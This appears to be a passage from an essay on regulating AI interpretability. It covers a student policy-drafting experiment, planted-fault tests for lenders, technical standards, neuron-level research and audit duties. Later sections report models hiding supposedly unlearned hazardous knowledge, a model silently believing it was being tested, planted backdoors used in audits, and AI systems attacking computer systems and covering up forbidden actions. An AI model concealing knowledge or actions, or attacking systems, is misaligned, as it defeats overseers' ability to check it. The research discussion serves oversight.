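A legislature could allow any type of model, rather than list forbidden ones, but require developers to make it interpretable before anyone uses it. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act has a similar requirement, but its phrase "sufficiently transparent" is too vague to show developers what to build or inspectors what to look for. A group of American researchers spent ten weeks in the summer of 2023 trying to write a more exact requirement.

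### Ten weeks of drafting and looking for loopholes

In *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2024), Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues paired two undergraduates. A sociology student who had taken courses on health policy wrote the rules, and a computer science student had to comply with them. A professor and a doctoral student from each field advised the students.

After a week of background reading, the students went through seven weekly rounds. In each, he drafted a policy, and she produced explanations and evidence for models that predicted outcomes such as sepsis, breast cancer or loan defaults. The models included boosted trees and neural networks that nobody could read directly. The whole team then discussed whether her response met the policy's wording and intent, and what to try next.

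She also often tried to comply in bad faith. In one round, she trained a sepsis model on unbalanced data so that its predictions would be biased. She then presented the bias as a design choice, explaining that the model relied heavily on age for people over 50 because they get sepsis more often, and otherwise treated age as unimportant. The policy side could tell something was wrong, and their questions helped expose the bias. The team found it easier to recognise a bad explanation than to agree on what makes a good one.

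Several phrases that looked reasonable on paper failed when she tried to follow them:

| What the drafter wanted | Wording he tried | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To tell patients and doctors about the tool | A plain-language statement of its "general functional nature" | The engineers named the type of model, which wasn't plain language, and didn't know what else to add |
| To show how sure the model was | The "confidence" of each output | This could mean the model's own score, the explanation tool's score or the model's accuracy |
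| To let experts choose the right measure of confidence | "Industry best practices" | The industry had not agreed on any |
| To prevent long, off-putting explanations | No more than three lines of 12-point type | Three lines could not hold an adequate explanation, and the limit ruled out most graphics |

He eventually dropped all the wording about confidence and length. Explanations then became longer but easier to understand.

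The drafts also left out things the policy side took for granted, such as the expectation that explanations should help people improve their health. For a model that predicted heart disease, the engineers' early explanation listed age and sex as the main factors. They later added a SHAP chart, which the policy didn't require, and it also showed the effect of cholesterol. The policy side preferred the chart because patients can do something about their cholesterol.

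At first, the team accepted evidence that was easy to document, such as where the data came from, accuracy for different groups, and the output of tools like SHAP. In week six, an adviser asked how a developer could make sure that users didn't misunderstand the model's output. The team realised that none of the evidence it had accepted would show whether users understood the output, and concluded that developers would often have to test their explanations on people.

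The week-seven draft was much more specific than the early ones. Its stated purpose was to respect the dignity and agency of the people using the tool and of those it affected. Developers had to write a guide at an eighth-grade reading level, with at least one example of good use and one of misuse. They also had to explain individual results. Anyone affected by a decision had to be told that an AI tool was involved, who used it, what it recommended, what significant personal data it used, and how to report misuse.

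Yet the researchers' own notes on this draft point out that it did not require developers to prove that their explanations worked. A developer could have complied by writing a guide at the right reading level, even if most users misunderstood it. The draft also did not limit the form of the model, so a legislature that wanted the models themselves to be readable would have had to add such a limit.

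Nahar and colleagues conclude that people with little experience can write meaningful policies in about two months, but they did not produce one they would widely recommend. They present their observations as hypotheses because they studied one pair of students working with public data and no finished products. The student who looked for loopholes also told the drafter about them, whereas a company with money at stake would look harder and not report what it found. The team talked until everyone agreed, while a regulator needs wording that still works when a company disagrees with it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how to draft a requirement than of how well one would hold up in a dispute.

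### What the wording has to settle

The failed drafts and the experiments in which readable models didn't help people catch mistakes suggest that a workable requirement has to specify six things. The table applies them to the lender, using illustrative numbers.

| Question | Wording that leaves it open | Wording the lender could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable to whom? | "Users" | Credit reviewers who did not build the model |
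| For what task? | "Understanding the model" | Finding faults that would lead to wrong decisions |
| At what stage? | "During development" | Before the model's first real decision, and again after each retraining |
| Measured how? | "Sufficiently" | Reviewers find at least 8 of 10 planted faults within two days |
| Checked by whom? | The lender certifies its own model | A tester chosen by the regulator plants the faults |
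| What happens on failure? | "Penalties may apply" | The lender may not use the model until it passes a new test |

An explanation that suits one group can be useless to another. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), developers need analyses that help them change a model's behaviour, doctors and other specialists need explanations in the terms of their own field, and auditors need summaries of the whole system. A rule on development would naturally require explanations for reviewers, because they can still have the model changed. Applicants would need separate rights later.

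"Understanding" is a poor test because people can disagree indefinitely about whether someone has achieved it. It is easier to judge whether reviewers can find a planted fault. The tester could take a copy of the lender's 50,000 records, pick 400 defaulters who had recently moved house, and change their labels to say they had repaid. The lender would train a model on the altered copy and give it to reviewers who didn't know what the tester had changed. Reviewers of a scoring table might soon notice that it gave people points for moving house, while reviewers of the 800 trees would have to rely on tools such as SHAP.

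If the reviewers passed anyway, the lender could keep its decision trees. The requirement would therefore encourage developers to use readable models without banning any type, and nobody would have to decide whether renamed trees count as a linear model.

The regulator should also run the test with a comparison group that can try inputs on the model but can't look inside it or use explanation tools. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers tend to grade interpretability methods "on a curve", comparing them with each other instead of with simpler alternatives. If the comparison group found as many faults, interpretability would have added nothing, and an output rule would do the same job more cheaply.

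A pass mark means little if the lender can keep trying. Suppose its reviewers have only a 60% chance of finding each fault. They would find at least 8 of 10 about 17% of the time. If the lender could take the test five times and report its best result, its chance of passing would be

1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.6, or 60%

With 40 planted faults and a pass mark of 32, the same reviewers would pass a single test less than 1% of the time. So the law should require lenders to report every attempt, and the regulator should pay for longer tests where mistakes would do the most harm.

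Who picks the tester also matters. Nahar and colleagues describe complaints that the Common Criteria, a computer security standard used to certify software, favours documentation over testing. Outside auditors can make things worse if they compete for customers by being lenient. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the testers and charging developers a fee to cover the cost.

A small penalty would not be enough. On the earlier figures, switching from the trees to the scoring table would cost the lender between $240,000 and $1.2 million for every 50,000 applicants. If the penalty for failing were a single fine of $100,000, the lender would do better to pay it and keep using a model its reviewers couldn't check. Withholding permission to use the model removes that option.

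### What technical standards offer so far

Legislatures often leave details like these to standards bodies. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write such standards, but the work ran late.

Existing international documents settle only some of the six questions. The engineering association IEEE published a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001, in 2021. It sets separate scales for groups such as users, the public and accident investigators, so it deals with the question of audience better than most laws do. A system moves up a scale by offering more information, for instance by letting a user ask why it has just done something, but the standard doesn't set a share of users who must understand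 the answer. The international bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, in 2025. It describes aims and methods as guidance, so a developer can't pass or fail it.

Teodorescu and colleagues mention another IEEE document, a guide to designing explainable systems, but think the field still lacks good measures. Earlier researchers proposed checklists, as well as scales that rate how satisfied people are with an explanation or how much they trust it. These measures are risky for a regulator to adopt. In the bar-exam study by Correll and colleagues, people who saw the most detail were the most willing to go along with a discriminatory model, so a developer might raise its satisfaction score by making its explanations worse. Teodorescu and colleagues want standard numerical measures, adapted to each field and supplemented by human judgement.

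They also show how hard it is to agree on terms. They complain about the AI Act's loose wording, but they define "interpretability" in two ways. Under the first definition, an interpretable model represents cause and effect in a form that people easily understand. Under the second, interpretability is the extent to which experts in the field can understand a model's outputs. A scoring table that relied on correlations might satisfy the second definition but not the first.

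They propose that developers assess their own systems every year on a public platform, subject to outside audits, and display a badge if they comply. This would be quick to set up. But the badge would mean little until a standards body had chosen a task and a pass mark.

Standards bodies could borrow the weekly cycle from the student experiment and have someone try to cheat each draft before publication. Nahar and colleagues found that getting past naive drafts took several weeks, so they favour long collaborations over short workshops and requests for comments. They suggest recruiting students, interns or freelancers to work under expert guidance, partly because relying on industry engineers would give companies too much influence.

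### How much of a large network people can read

For tabular data, a developer that fails the test can use a scoring table or an additive model instead. Developers of large language models have no such alternative, so a mandate would depend on how well researchers can interpret the networks themselves.

Researchers have long hoped to understand neural networks by studying individual neurons, the units in a network's hidden layers. Many gave up on this because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. If so, people have to use a second model to separate the concepts before they can study the network.

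In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, calling each a "pole". In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

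On this account, most of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that gradually extend their original function. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire, and that only a few neurons matter at any moment. One model the researchers tested uses only selected parts of itself to process each word or word fragment. They kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in those parts and switched off the rest, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

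Cammarata's own caveats count against a law requiring developers to explain 90% of their neurons. The essay presents a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on choices such as how much weak activity to count and what qualifies as one job. Cammarata warns against treating the figure as precise or optimising it directly. A legal duty would give developers a strong reason to optimise it, and they could probably raise their scores by ignoring weak activity.

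The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore about 3.3 million poles. If 2% to 4% of these are unexplained, that is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. A dangerous behaviour might not involve any of the unexplained poles, but nobody could tell that from the percentage.

People can also understand the parts of a network without understanding what they do together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for every word or word fragment to limit the rise in its error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Based on the sizes of the networks, that is an increase from roughly 14,000 neurons to 290,000.

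As with the lender's 800 trees, working out what the neurons do together is harder than reading a description of each one. An inspector who read one description every second would finish all 290,000 in about 80 hours. Software can read them much faster, and most questions about a model should involve far fewer neurons.

Access is another obstacle. Orgad and colleagues note that most methods require a model's weights and internal activity, which companies often keep secret for their most powerful models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the companies knows whether the findings apply to closed models, but expects some of them to. A law could give inspectors access, but it couldn't guarantee that the methods would work.

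### Finding a danger and ruling one out

Interpretability can already reveal things that tests of a model's outputs miss. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that scored lower on cybersecurity questions after unlearning. They looked at the models' neurons and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A regulator who saw only the lower scores might have approved these models, even though someone might later recover the knowledge.

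The same study shows why a law shouldn't prescribe one technique. Neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Neurons were generally better than a keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. A law that required developers to use neurons for every purpose would sometimes make them use a worse tool.

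A regulator would often want to know that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. Showing this is much harder than finding such a mechanism, because it means accounting for everything the model might do. Orgad and colleagues consider this kind of verification a central problem for regulation, and describe it as "largely unsolved" even when anyone can download the weights. They also think that nobody can fully establish a model's goals without interpretability. If they are right on both counts, regulators need evidence that researchers can't yet supply.

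One newer approach translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool, built at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. One copy receives the numbers from a point inside the model and writes a description of them. The other receives only the description and produces a reconstruction of the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

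Anthropic used this tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed that someone was testing it but didn't say so. A reader of the model's written reasoning would have missed this. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the two copies could in principle learn to use words in ways that help them rebuild the numbers but mislead a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods, and a regulator would have to require similar checks.

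Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, explained that the team was now concentrating on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another is that investigators need to find out why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

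Lindsey writes that as models do more thinking they don't write down, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor their internal activity directly. Because these tools still need improvement and evaluation, they are a weak basis for a legal standard, though a regulator could ask developers to report how well the tools work.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, describes a move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to work on particular problems. Cammarata could still be right, since people may be able to read most neurons long before anyone can explain a whole network. But a legislature can't reasonably require every developer to achieve full explanation by a fixed date when two leading laboratories have stopped making it their main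 goal.

### A duty to succeed or a duty to try

A legislature could require developers to understand their models to a set standard, or to make a serious attempt and report how far they got.

A duty to reach a standard suits the lender. Its reviewers can take a test that somebody knows how to pass. If they fail it with the trees, the lender can use a scoring table instead, so the regulator can refuse permission without ending consumer lending.

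For a large language model, the same duty would probably work badly. If the standard required a full explanation of the model, no capable model could meet it, and the law would amount to a ban. A legislature that wants a ban should debate it openly rather than impose it through a technical definition. If the standard were low enough for existing models to pass, developers could meet it by reporting a favourable count of readable neurons, and the public might take that as proof of safety.

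A duty to investigate a model and report the results would fit the science better. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to search it for specified dangers, such as hidden behaviours or knowledge it was supposed to have unlearned. The developer would report which tools it used, how much work it did, what it found and what it still couldn't explain. An outside team would get enough access to repeat part of the work.

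Planting faults in a model would help here too, because it would show how well the search finds them. Researchers already train models to misbehave in hidden ways and then see whether auditors can find the problem. In one such test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents their translation tool. These agents did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the misbehaving model's training data.

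Suppose that one model in ten has a serious hidden fault, and that the auditors find 90% of planted faults and never raise a false alarm. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the chance that a model still has one after a clean audit is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If the auditors find only half of the real faults, the chance is about 5.3%. Both figures are lower than the 10% the regulator started with, but whether either is low enough depends on what the model will do. Nobody knows how closely planted faults resemble those that arise by themselves, so the report should not present the more favourable figure as a fact.

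A developer could meet a duty to try by hiring a weak audit team and filing a long report, and then release the model. Coglianese's worry about "rote paperwork exercises" applies here. If the law punished developers for every fault their own audits uncovered, it would also accidentally encourage them to look less carefully. It should instead penalize developers who search too little, hide what they find, or release a model without dealing with a serious fault.

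The law could also attach consequences to the audit results without setting a single pass mark. A developer whose auditors found most of the planted faults might be allowed to let its model act with less supervision, while one whose auditors found few would have to keep people checking the model's actions. Developers would then have a commercial reason to improve their interpretability tools. Orgad and colleagues similarly suggest judging interpretability by whether it makes oversight cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing a model's use.

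Regulators could turn the duty to try into a duty to succeed on particular tasks as the reports accumulated. If several developers routinely found 18 of 20 planted backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), regulators would have grounds to reject a model whose auditors found only 6. They should still set the minimum well below 18, because a score of 18 out of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 68% to 99%.
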